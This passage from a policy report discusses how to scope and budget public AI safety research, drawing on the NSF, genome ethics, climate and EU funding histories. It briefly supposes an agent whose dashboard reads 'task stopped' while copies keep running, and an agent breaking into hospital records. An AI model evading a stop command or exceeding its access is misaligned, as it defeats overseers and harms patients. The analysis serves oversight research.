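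The directorate stayed small. Social Science Space's *NSF's Embattled SBE Directorate Shown as Agency's Policy Heavyweight* (2026) gives the directorate's 2025 budget request as $320 million out of $10.18 billion, or about 3 per cent. The next smallest directorate had $808 million. The same article reports that US government policy documents cite its research more than any other directorate's, which is some evidence that officials use the work. The comparison favours social science, though, because policy papers on subjects such as schools or prisons have little reason to cite astronomy.

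In January 2026 the directorate announced that it would replace its three divisions with five sections, as AERA's *NSF Updates* (2026) reported. The Trump administration's budget request of 3 April then proposed to abolish the directorate and cut the whole NSF's budget by 54 per cent, according to the American Political Science Association's *Statement on the Proposed Elimination of the Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences* (2026), published a week later.

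FABBS's *NSF Taking Steps to Diminish, if not Dismantle, SBE Directorate* (2026), written for a federation of behavioural science societies, reports that the NSF began acting on the budget request within hours, without waiting for Congress to respond, and that its leaders told staff at an internal meeting that they intended to close the directorate. By 20 May the directorate had made "essentially no research awards" that year, according to Clancy (2026), in *Social science at the NSF*. In August the NSF announced $1.5 billion of new funding opportunities, none of them from the directorate. The directorate had also not replaced departing programme officers, according to McMurray (2026), in *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science*.

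Several of these sources come from groups campaigning to save the directorate. COSSA's *SBE Messaging Guide* (2026) repeats a rumour that the directorate's share of the NSF's budget would fall to 1 per cent in 2026. But the missing funding calls are easy to check, and news reports support the campaigners' claim that the directorate is shrinking. Even if Congress saves it in the 2027 budget, a young economist who needed a grant in 2026 may have gone elsewhere.

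An AI programme might have counted on others to do some of the work now at risk. The NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* had listed job creation and the effects of emerging technologies among the directorate's subjects. A safety agency that turned away labour economists in 2024 because the NSF funded such research would have had to reconsider two years later. Other parts of the NSF may still fund some of it. The computer science directorate has long supported research on how people use computers, but it is less suited to funding a study of pay.

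### The genome project's separate ethics programme

The Human Genome Project, which set out to sequence all human DNA, planned for research into the ethical and social effects of its science before an accident or an outside critic prompted it. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, became the first head of genome research at the NIH in 1988 and announced that his office would spend part of its money on this work. He had the history of eugenics in mind, and a project that looked careless about discrimination would also have been easier to attack in Congress.

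The NIH and the Department of Energy, which jointly ran the American genome project, reserved 3 to 5 per cent of their annual genome budgets for a programme on ethical, legal and social implications, usually known as ELSI. In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum at the NIH's genome centre. Governments and agencies still use set-asides of this kind. Their main attraction is that the reserved money grows with the science budget. If the genome budget doubles from $100 million to $200 million, the ethics budget goes from $5 million to $10 million without anyone having to argue for it. But the increase doesn't depend on need, so the ethics budget doubles even if the number of good proposals stays the same.

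The programme paid lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to study questions such as how people react to genetic test results and what employers and insurers might do with those results. It gave a new field unusually steady funding. Jean McEwen, Joy Boyer and colleagues reviewed its first two decades in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program of the National Human Genome Research Institute* (2014) and concluded that it had significantly influenced genome research, medicine and public policy. Several of them worked for the institute, so outside evidence is needed too.

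The best candidate for a law that ELSI research helped bring about is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops American employers and health insurers from using genetic information against people. The research helped to define the problem, but members of Congress had been introducing bills on it since 1995, and patients' groups had pressed for them, so nobody can tell how much later the law would have come without the ELSI programme. The Act doesn't cover life insurance, one of the uses of genetic information that worried people from the beginning.

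Critics thought the ELSI programme was too far removed from policymakers. In its 1992 report *Designing Genetic Information Policy*, the House Committee on Government Operations argued that the project needed an independent body to review its social effects and turn research into recommendations. A scholar with an ELSI grant could publish evidence that insurers were misusing genetic tests, but there was no designated body to receive it.

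A related complaint was that the programme was too separate from the science. Most grants went to outsiders who studied what would happen once the sequence existed, and biologists could continue sequencing without reading their work. American planners drew this lesson for nanotechnology. A 2003 law called for research on social and ethical concerns to be integrated with the technical work "insofar as possible". In *Lessons learned from the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications program (ELSI)* (2005), Erik Fisher used the genome programme's weaknesses to argue for taking that request seriously.

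Keeping the ethics research separate also had advantages. Laboratory directors could not spend its money on sequencing equipment, and scholars who did not work in the laboratories had less to lose by criticising them. McEwen and colleagues expected closer integration to increase the programme's influence, but worried about how its researchers would then stay independent. The researchers were already not fully independent, because their grants came from the agency that ran the project.

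### How much climate money goes to social science

In *The misallocation of climate research funding* (2020), Indra Overland and Benjamin Sovacool analysed 4.3 million grants, worth $1.3 trillion, from 333 funders around the world. They found that between 1990 and 2018 the natural and technical sciences received 770 per cent more money for climate research than the social sciences did. Only 0.12 per cent of all research funding went to the social science of climate mitigation, which studies how to get people, firms and governments to cut emissions.

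Both figures are easy to misread. "770 per cent more" means 8.7 times as much, so social science received about a tenth of the combined total. The 0.12 per cent is a share of all research money, including money for cancer and particle physics. If climate research received 4 per cent of that money (an invented figure), the social science of mitigation would receive 3 per cent of climate research funding, which is still low but 25 times as large as 0.12 per cent.

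Money is also a poor measure of effort when costs differ. A climate physicist may need a research ship, while a political scientist may need a salary and a survey. If each researcher in the natural and technical sciences cost twice as much as one in the social sciences, social scientists with a tenth of the money would make up about 18 per cent of the researchers. Some natural science spending also buys observations that economists use, such as temperature records.

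Any count across 4.3 million grant descriptions has to rely on search terms and subject labels. A study of why households refuse heat pumps is about climate mitigation, but a search for "climate" will miss it if the applicant wrote only about housing and energy bills. A £10 million engineering project that includes a £2 million team of sociologists may be labelled entirely as engineering. Grants also exclude most of the salaries that universities pay from their own funds. This omission may matter more for economists, who need little equipment, than for researchers who can't start without it. All three errors would make social science look smaller than it is, but they would have to be very large to close a gap of nearly nine to one.

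"Misallocation" is the hardest word to justify. Overland and Sovacool argue that the remaining puzzles are largely about attitudes, norms, incentives and politics, so more of the money should go to studying them. They may well be right. But a 10 per cent share is too low only if the next million dollars would do more good in social science than in, say, battery research, and a count of past grants can't show that. Some of the political obstacles may also need a decision more than another study.

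### Which lessons carry over to AI

The closest parallel is with the control room. A person supervising an AI agent usually sees a summary of its work, much as the staff at Three Mile Island saw a panel showing that a valve had closed. Suppose an agent's dashboard shows "task stopped" because the software has sent a stop command, while copies of the agent are still running elsewhere. A better model or a more careful supervisor would not necessarily fix that. Somebody has to study what people infer from the display, and a small test like Whitten and Tygar's might find the fault in a week.

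Security economics applies to AI almost as well. AI developers bear only part of the harm their systems cause, as banks did when customers had to absorb fraud losses. In both cases, a technical team can build a good safeguard that nobody has a reason to buy.

Other parts of the nuclear comparison are weaker. Plant operators are a small, licensed workforce, and the regulator could require new training and instruments after 1979. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without any training, and most AI safety institutes can't order a company to change anything. Research on chatbot users may therefore be harder to put into practice than the nuclear research was, even if its findings are just as good.

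The genome programme is a poor guide to how separate the social and technical research teams should be. An ethicist could study insurance discrimination without touching a sequencing machine, because the harm came from what people did with the results. A psychologist who studies persuasion needs the model itself, preferably before release, and may need an engineer to change its instructions between experiments, so separation would hinder her much more than it hindered the ethicists. The labour economists are more like the ethicists, since most of the data they need is in payroll and tax records.

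Climate is the weakest parallel. The argument for moving climate funding towards social science depends on scientists having long understood the physical cause of warming, and nobody understands the inside of a frontier AI model nearly so well. Giving social research 10 per cent of an AI programme because climate funders did, or 40 per cent because they should have, would therefore be unjustified.

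Separate and integrated research are vulnerable in different ways when budgets change. A separate unit has its own staff and reviewers, but a government that dislikes the subject can find and close it, as happened to the social scientists at the NSF. Researchers spread among technical teams are harder to remove in one decision, but their managers may assign them to whatever is urgent, as happened at the nuclear regulator after 1987. Before 1985 that regulator had a small human-factors programme inside an engineering agency, but the programme still lost its funding.

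The nuclear regulator's spending on human factors rose sixteenfold between 1978 and 1982, but the programme had closed by the end of 1985. This timing may be relevant to the UK, where the AI Security Institute's budget increase also followed a run of incidents. If a similar programme began a five-year study of chatbot users when its spending peaked, it would close before the study finished.

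## Writing the mandate and dividing the budget

A long study of chatbot users will continue after public alarm fades only if the mandate or the budget protects it, which is easiest to arrange before the agency hires anyone. The funder should also write the mandate before dividing the budget. Otherwise it will be tempted to write a purpose that justifies the division it has already made.

### Eight steps

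1. State the purpose in one sentence. The UK government set up its AI Economics Institute to "build and maintain the analytical capability needed to assess AI's economic impacts". An official can tell from this that a forecasting model belongs there and a retraining scheme does not.
2. Find out who already funds what, with amounts and end dates. This means calling research councils, regulators, foundations and companies.
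3. Choose a definition of AI safety, and try it on half a dozen borderline projects before adopting it.
4. Apply the four tests (importance, tractability, additionality and public advantage) to the topics that fit the definition.
5. Assign each rejected topic to a named body that has agreed to take it and has money for it.
6. Decide which topics the agency's own staff will study and which it will pay others to study.
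7. Set each topic's share of the budget.
8. Fix a review date and name the person who will run the review.

A public funder has to map existing funders before applying the tests, because nobody can estimate additionality without that map. It sets budget shares late in the process because they depend on costs, and a topic that needs a secure building costs far more than one that needs a survey.

Funders are most likely to skip the fifth step. In his 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle wrote that his department was addressing bias "through initiatives like" a grant scheme, and gave no sums or dates. A more useful entry would read: "Discrimination by hiring software: Equality Regulator, £3 million a year until March 2030, agreed with its chief executive." If no body will sign such an entry, the funder can take the topic back or announce that the government will not study it, either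 of which is better than letting each body assume that another is studying it.

In-house research suits work that needs secret knowledge, unreleased models or an answer within weeks. Grants suit work that several teams should try in different ways and then publish. Experiments on people may need both, because the agency may have the model while a university has the ethics committee. Some of the researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said that non-profits and companies often lack formal ethics review, and a manager at one non-profit deals with this by funding student fellowships at universities. A new agency could also fund such fellowships until it has its own ethics committee.

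### Three ways to organise the work

A government can put everything in one broad agency, set up several specialist bodies, or combine a narrow agency with a grant stream that covers many more subjects.

| | One broad agency | Several specialist bodies | Narrow agency with broad grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can move staff to a new topic within days | Slow to set up, then quick within each subject | Quick in-house, but a grant round takes months |
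| Secrecy | Needs separate offices and computer systems | Easy to protect secrets, hard to share findings | Secret work stays in-house |
| Duplication | Low | High unless somebody coordinates | Moderate |
| Political exposure | One unpopular project can endanger the whole budget | A government can close one body and keep the rest | The core is safe, but the grants are easy to cut |
| Topics that fall between bodies | Few, though managers may neglect some | Many | Some, which an open call can pick up |

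The UK has several specialist bodies whose work could overlap. In one hypothetical case, an AI agent gets into a hospital's records through a software flaw, and the night staff ignore the warning on their screens. HM Treasury announced plans in October 2026 that include a £70 million centre to find such flaws and a £60 million programme of automated cyber defence. The AI Security Institute tests models for the skills involved, and the new National Agentic Security Unit will investigate rogue agents, according to Professional Security. The incident would fall at least partly within the remit of all four. None of the published descriptions mentions staff ignoring warnings, although the Institute's work on societal resilience might cover it. The announcements are short, so officials may have settled privately who would handle what.

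A coordinator can reduce overlap more easily than gaps. Two bodies that want to take on the same incident will soon find out about each other, but if neither wants to do the study of the night staff, no dispute arises to reveal the gap. One remedy is to write up ten such cases each year and ask each body separately whether it would take them. Any case that none of them would take needs to be assigned to someone.

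The narrow agency with broad grants is probably the best of the three designs for a government starting with a large budget and few existing institutions. It lets testers with security clearances work closely with intelligence agencies while psychologists and economists publish freely from universities. Its main weakness is that a minister looking for savings can cancel next year's grants without dismissing any civil servants. The budget therefore needs a protected minimum for grants. A small country can rarely afford more than one body, so a broad agency that works on only a few topics at a time suits it better.

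### Three kinds of clause

Suppose an official has to decide whether the agency may fund a study comparing age groups, to test if older people follow a chatbot's wrong medical advice more often than younger people. The proposal involves reliability, influence on people and differences between groups. Because the official wants to keep her job, she will refuse anything that looks doubtful.

A purpose clause sets a goal and leaves the topics open:

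> The Institute exists to reduce serious harm to the public from advanced AI systems, through research in any discipline.

She would probably approve the study, because wrong medical advice to millions of people could do serious harm and the clause allows research from any discipline. She would find it harder to refuse other ministries that want help with their own AI projects, since almost any project might prevent some serious harm. A purpose clause therefore needs a published list of priorities that she can cite when she refuses a request.

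A closed topic list makes refusals easy:

> The Institute shall carry out research on (a) cyber-attacks, (b) biological and chemical weapons, and (c) loss of human control over AI systems.

She would refuse the medical study, since it fits none of the three topics, but accept a very similar experiment on whether novices follow a chatbot's instructions for growing a virus. AI companies may like this clause because they know what the agency will test. But if a new danger appears, somebody has to amend the text before work can start. Putting "topics including" before the list would solve that problem but bring back some of the uncertainty of the purpose clause.

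An exclusion clause might read:

> The Institute shall not work on bias or related social issues.

The official notices that the study compares two age groups, which looks like research on bias. She might refuse the study or ask the researchers to drop the comparison. Without the comparison, they would learn how often people follow bad advice but not who most needs protection. She would be even more cautious if the legislature had also cut the budget, as Congress did when it passed the Dickey Amendment on gun research.

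A government with good reason to exclude a topic can do it with much less damage:

> The Institute shall not fund research whose main purpose is to measure discrimination by employers. The Equality Regulator will fund that research. The Institute may compare groups of people in any other study.

From this version, she can tell what is barred, who will do the barred work, and that the medical study is allowed. She still has to judge the proposal's "main purpose", but she can do that by reading it.

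A good mandate would combine the purpose clause with an open list of first priorities, any exclusions in this narrow form, and a review date. The wording on how the agency chooses its work also needs care. The UK government wants "live policy questions" to shape the AI Economics Institute's research agenda. That should make its findings useful to ministers, but a cautious manager could take it as a reason to postpone a ten-year study that no minister has asked for. Adding "and questions likely to become important within ten years" would give the manager wording to cite in support of the study.

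Ministers also change scope without rewriting the mandate. In the letter that excluded bias, Kyle also told the AI Security Institute to lead the testing of models "wherever they come from, open or closed". HM Treasury said the Institute's extra £120 million would pay for testing, research and "developing technical standards", but standards were not among the functions in its 2023 founding paper. Both additions may be sensible, but a new employee would have to read a policy paper, a letter and a budget announcement to learn what the Institute is for. A funder should therefore publish one current text and date every change to it.

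### Keeping the scope open

A set-aside protects a kind of research that managers would otherwise cut first. The American genome programme reserved a percentage of its money for ethical and social research, and an AI agency could do the same for research on people. The rule has to define which projects qualify. If any project with a user survey does, technical teams will add surveys and claim the money. A stricter rule could require that at least half of a project's budget pay for work with human participants, under a lead researcher who has run such studies before.

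A set-aside should be a minimum, but managers can easily treat it as a maximum and turn down good proposals once they have spent it. It can also force an agency to fund poor ones. If the minimum is £12 million and the panel finds only £8 million of good work, the agency could carry £4 million into the next year and spend part of it on training. If the money is still unspent after two years, the minimum is probably too high.

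An open call has no fixed topics. Applicants explain how their project would reduce harm from AI and why it does not fit an existing programme. At £400,000 a grant, £10 million would fund 25 projects. The agency can cap the share that goes to any subject with its own budget line, so that established fields don't take most of the money. It should also ask for a two-page proposal first, because people from outside the field won't spend a month on a full application with a small chance of success.

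Mixed review panels work only if the specialists have a say over their own methods. Suppose a panel of four computer scientists and a psychologist scores a persuasion experiment, and a proposal needs an average of 7 out of 10. The psychologist gives it 9 and the others give it 5, so it averages 5.8 and fails, as it would have without the psychologist. The agency could instead have two or three psychologists decide whether the method is sound, and then have the whole panel judge how much the answer matters.

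The survey by Bo and colleagues suggests this would help. They asked researchers to rate methods with and without human participants for studying four AI risks. Sociotechnical researchers preferred the methods with human participants, and technical researchers had a significantly weaker preference, by about a third of a point. The gap is modest, but it could decide whether proposals near the cut-off are funded.

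A review trigger is an event that obliges the agency to reconsider its scope before the scheduled date. The obvious triggers are a serious incident and a model that passes a capability threshold set in advance. A large change in another organisation's funding should also count, for example if a body that took on a topic the agency rejected loses its budget.

Relying on incidents alone would pull the programme towards sudden harms. The Straits Times reported that the British government announced more money for AI security two days after the website shutdowns of 22 October 2026. Officials must have planned the increase earlier, but months of incidents had prepared the public for it. Loneliness and a slow fall in hiring never cause sudden events like the shutdowns, so they need statistical triggers, such as a doubling of the share of British adults who use AI every day for company or emotional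 support, which is now 4 per cent.

A trigger should lead to a decision on whether to change the programme's scope. The director could have 60 days to publish a page giving the decision and the reasons for it. Without a deadline, the agency can leave the scope under review until the next incident. The agency also needs a full review about every three years, even if nothing triggers one. It should give research teams at least a year's notice before closing a topic.

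### What happened when the EU required social research

The European Union has spent more than a decade trying to get social scientists into technical projects. *SSH integration*, the European Commission's web page on including the social sciences and humanities, describes Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014–2020, as the first to do this systematically. The Commission flags the topics where these disciplines would clearly add something and expects applicants on those topics to include them. According to ERA Portal Austria (2021), the law behind the next programme, Horizon Europe, extends the principle to all its activities and calls for the Commission to consider such expertise when it appoints outside experts.

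For the Commission's *Integration of Social Sciences and Humanities in Horizon 2020*, Kania and Bucksch (2020) went through the grant agreements of 391 flagged projects by hand and compared them with those from earlier years.

| Year | Flagged projects with a social science partner | Share of their budget going to such partners | "Good" integration | No integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 71% | 21% | 40% | 28% |
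| 2015 | 84% | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| 2016 | 71% | 20% | 49% | 29% |
| 2017 | 86% | 22% | 55% | 22% |
| 2018 | 86% | 22% | 65% | 11% |

A project earned a "good" rating if social science partners accounted for more than 10 per cent each of its partners, budget and work, and if at least two social science disciplines took part. Kania and Bucksch call these thresholds "in a sense arbitrary". Raising the 10 per cent thresholds to 20 per cent lowers the share of good projects in 2018 from 65 to 49 per cent.

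This measure shows an improvement, but it counts only people and money. A €4 million project could score "good" by including an economist and a sociologist who spend €450,000 on a survey that the engineers never read. More projects crossed the 10 per cent lines, but social scientists' share of the flagged budget hardly moved in five years. The count can also be too low, because an organisation qualifies as a social science partner only if at least 66 per cent of its experts on the project come from those disciplines. A team of five psychologists and five engineers does not qualify.

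The European Alliance for Social Sciences and Humanities (EASSH), a lobby group for these disciplines, reads the results much less favourably. Its response to the 2018 data, *SSH integration in Horizon 2020*, called social research "poorly integrated" even in topics the Commission had picked out as needing it. Its *SSH integration analysis* (2024) looked at health research, where 51 per cent of flagged projects had fair or good integration by the Commission's method. When EASSH sorted projects by subject with the Commission's own software, only 23 per cent had a social science focus. About 4 per cent of the publications from those projects were in social science or humanities journals.

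EASSH has an interest in finding too little social science, and its measures probably undercount it. The software reads only a project's summary, which may leave out a small sociology team. The measures may also miss a psychologist who works with doctors and publishes in a medical journal. But the Commission's method probably overcounts, because it counts a partner whatever it contributes. The true share may well lie between 23 and 51 per cent.

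EASSH still wants to keep the flags because flagged topics have more social science. In health, these fields produced under 2 per cent of publications across all topics, about half their share in flagged topics. That comparison overstates the effect of flagging, because the Commission flags topics that already suit social scientists. It could test the policy more fairly by flagging a random half of the borderline topics and comparing the resulting projects with those from the other half.

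Horizon Europe flagged more topics for social science and humanities input without much visible change in output. ERA Portal Austria's *New report looks at SSH integration in the first years of Horizon* (2025) reports that flagged topics received 41 per cent of the budget for the programme's main collaborative projects in 2021–2023, up from 33 per cent under Horizon 2020. Of the flagged projects, 88 per cent had at least one social science partner. EASSH's *SSH integration* (2025) found that 7.5 per cent of publications were in social science and humanities fields, compared with 7.1 per cent under Horizon 2020. In security research, these fields' share of publications fell from 13 to 6.7 per cent, although the two programmes define that area differently. The publication figures also cover unflagged topics, so they aren't directly comparable with the 88 per cent.

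According to slides from an EASSH meeting, Horizon Europe has social scientists assess the social science part of each proposal, and project officers later have to say whether the project is "adequately integrating" those disciplines. Science|Business reported that policymakers still had no clear picture of what the social scientists contributed. EASSH suggests comparing funded projects with rejected ones to see whether social scientists aren't applying or are applying and being turned down.

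The EU's experience suggests that a requirement can get social scientists onto projects, but it doesn't show that the requirement changes the research. Social scientists also receive less money than a funder might expect. In 2018, flagged topics received €1.9 billion of the €5.3 billion total. Social science partners got 22 per cent of that €1.9 billion, or about 8 per cent of the total, even counting a separate programme devoted mainly to social research. The same share of a £100 million AI programme would give social scientists about £8 million. An agency that wants more than that should reserve money for studies that social scientists lead, and ask each mixed project to name one decision that its social research changed.

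### Dividing £100 million

The budgets below are invented. The middle column is for a country that already has an institute for the economics of AI, and the last column is for a much smaller programme.

| Budget line | £100m a year | £100m, economics institute exists | £5m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and security | 45 | 45 | 3.7, on one topic |
| Alignment | 20 | 20 | – |
| Behavioural research | 12 | 13 | 0.5 |
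| Systemic risk | 8 | 10 | – |
| Economics | 5 | 1 | – |
| Open call | 10 | 11 | 0.5 |
| Contact with foreign institutes | Within other lines | Within other lines | 0.3 |

Evaluations and security get the most because they have high fixed costs and much of the work needs a government. At £180,000 a year each, including overheads, 110 specialists would cost about £20 million. Computing might take another £13 million, and a secure test site with cleared staff £12 million. Halving this £45 million budget would leave £22.5 million, which is less than the £25 million needed for computing and the test site alone.

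Almost all of the £20 million for alignment would go on grants. At the Alignment Project's average of about £450,000, £18 million would fund about 40 grants a year, and the rest would pay for staff to run the programme. Alignment may matter more than anything else on the list, but foundations and companies already support it and few people can do it. Much more public money might mainly raise researchers' salaries, but with much less the field would depend on a few private donors.

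Behavioural research gets £12 million a year because a smaller budget could not pay for both a large laboratory trial and other work. A trial with 860 novices might cost £8 million, or £4 million a year over two years. That leaves £3 million a year for persuasion experiments and a standing panel of volunteers, £3 million for grants, and £2 million for joint posts where technical researchers learn to run human studies.

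The £8 million for systemic risk would pay for 20 grants of £200,000 and a team of about 20 people who work with bank and energy supervisors. The £5 million for economics could pay for 20 economists at £120,000 each and leave £2.6 million for linking records and commissioning outside work. This is the easiest part of the budget to attack, because it is half of what HM Treasury promised for similar work and will seem absurdly small to anyone who expects mass unemployment. But the main thing economists lack is data on which firms use AI, and spending more on salaries would not persuade a tax authority to share its records. The £5 million would be too low, however, if universities and central banks stopped paying for labour economics.

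Supporters of a narrow programme would move the £25 million for behavioural, systemic and economic research into security. That would fund about 140 more specialists, more than doubling the staff, but a new agency would struggle to recruit that many good ones. The UK's institute, one of the largest of its kind, had little more than 100 technical staff. An extra £1 million is therefore likely to achieve more in the smaller fields, at least in the first few years. Supporters of a broad programme could reply that 65 per cent for technical work is still too much, and they may be right. If panels keep finding excellent behavioural proposals in the open call, that would be some evidence for their view, and the behavioural budget should grow.

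The evidence does not show that 12 is better than 10 or 15. The director should be able to move up to £5 million between lines each year, as long as they publish the reason and no line falls below its minimum.

### Dividing £5 million

Cutting every line of the large budget to a twentieth would be a mistake for a £5 million programme. Economics would get £250,000, enough for two people, and the evaluation team could not afford a secure site. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts what $10 million could achieve in a single research area over two years. That is about £3.7 million a year, so the programme can fund one area at that scale and very little else.

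For funding under $10 million, O'Brien and colleagues recommend independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools that help people oversee AI systems, and test environments for groups of interacting agents. They also list eight areas that experts rated very important but not tractable at this scale, including supply-chain security and protecting the keys that guard a model's weights. A small country should leave those areas to larger countries.

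A small country should choose one topic that large countries have little reason to study. It could, for example, test whether models' safeguards still work in the national language, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers rarely test. Half a million pounds would pay for several experiments on how people use chatbots, because online participants cost little. Another £300,000 would employ two or three people to follow the work of foreign institutes and explain it to ministers. The mandate can still have a broad purpose clause, so that the country can change its topic without a new law.

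### When an economics institute already exists

Before cutting the economics line to zero and spending the £5 million elsewhere, the funder should check which questions the existing institute will answer. If the safety agency and an institute like the British one both avoid work that others could do equally well, each may leave studying the risk of simultaneous bank failures to the other.

The middle budget therefore moves £2 million to systemic risk and makes the safety agency clearly responsible for it. It keeps £1 million for joint posts, so that economists see forecasts of what new models will be able to do, and divides the remaining £2 million between behavioural research and the open call. A later budget could cut the economics institute's funding, so the safety agency's mandate could require £4 million to return to the economics line the year after the institute closes or loses half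 its budget.

### Signs that the scope has gone wrong

The clearest sign of trouble is a discipline that the programme claims to cover but has not staffed. If an agency has claimed for 18 months to study influence on people without hiring a psychologist, the problem is probably in its job advertisements. They may require programming skills that few psychologists have, or offer a junior post with no manager who understands the work.

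The director can learn as much from missing applications as from rejected ones. If nobody proposes work on a topic that the mandate allows, the director should call ten researchers and ask why. Some may not have heard of the programme, and others may think the topic is unwelcome. Researchers also disguise their work. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about slipping in the questions that seemed important while "making it still look like an AI research PhD". When applicants to a public programme start asking which words to avoid, its actual scope no longer matches the written one.

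Funders can also spot problems in the budget figures. If spending on behavioural research comes to exactly the minimum every year, that suggests managers treat the set-aside as a limit. If most of that money goes out in the last month of the financial year, they are probably funding whatever is available. And if the winners of the open call look just like the winners of the fixed programmes, the same people are probably reviewing both.

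A scope can also be too wide. One sign is that test results arrive after the model's release because the testers spent the spring helping other ministries, or that each team has only two people and loses one. Another is that the agency's director struggles to name a request she turned down in the past year.
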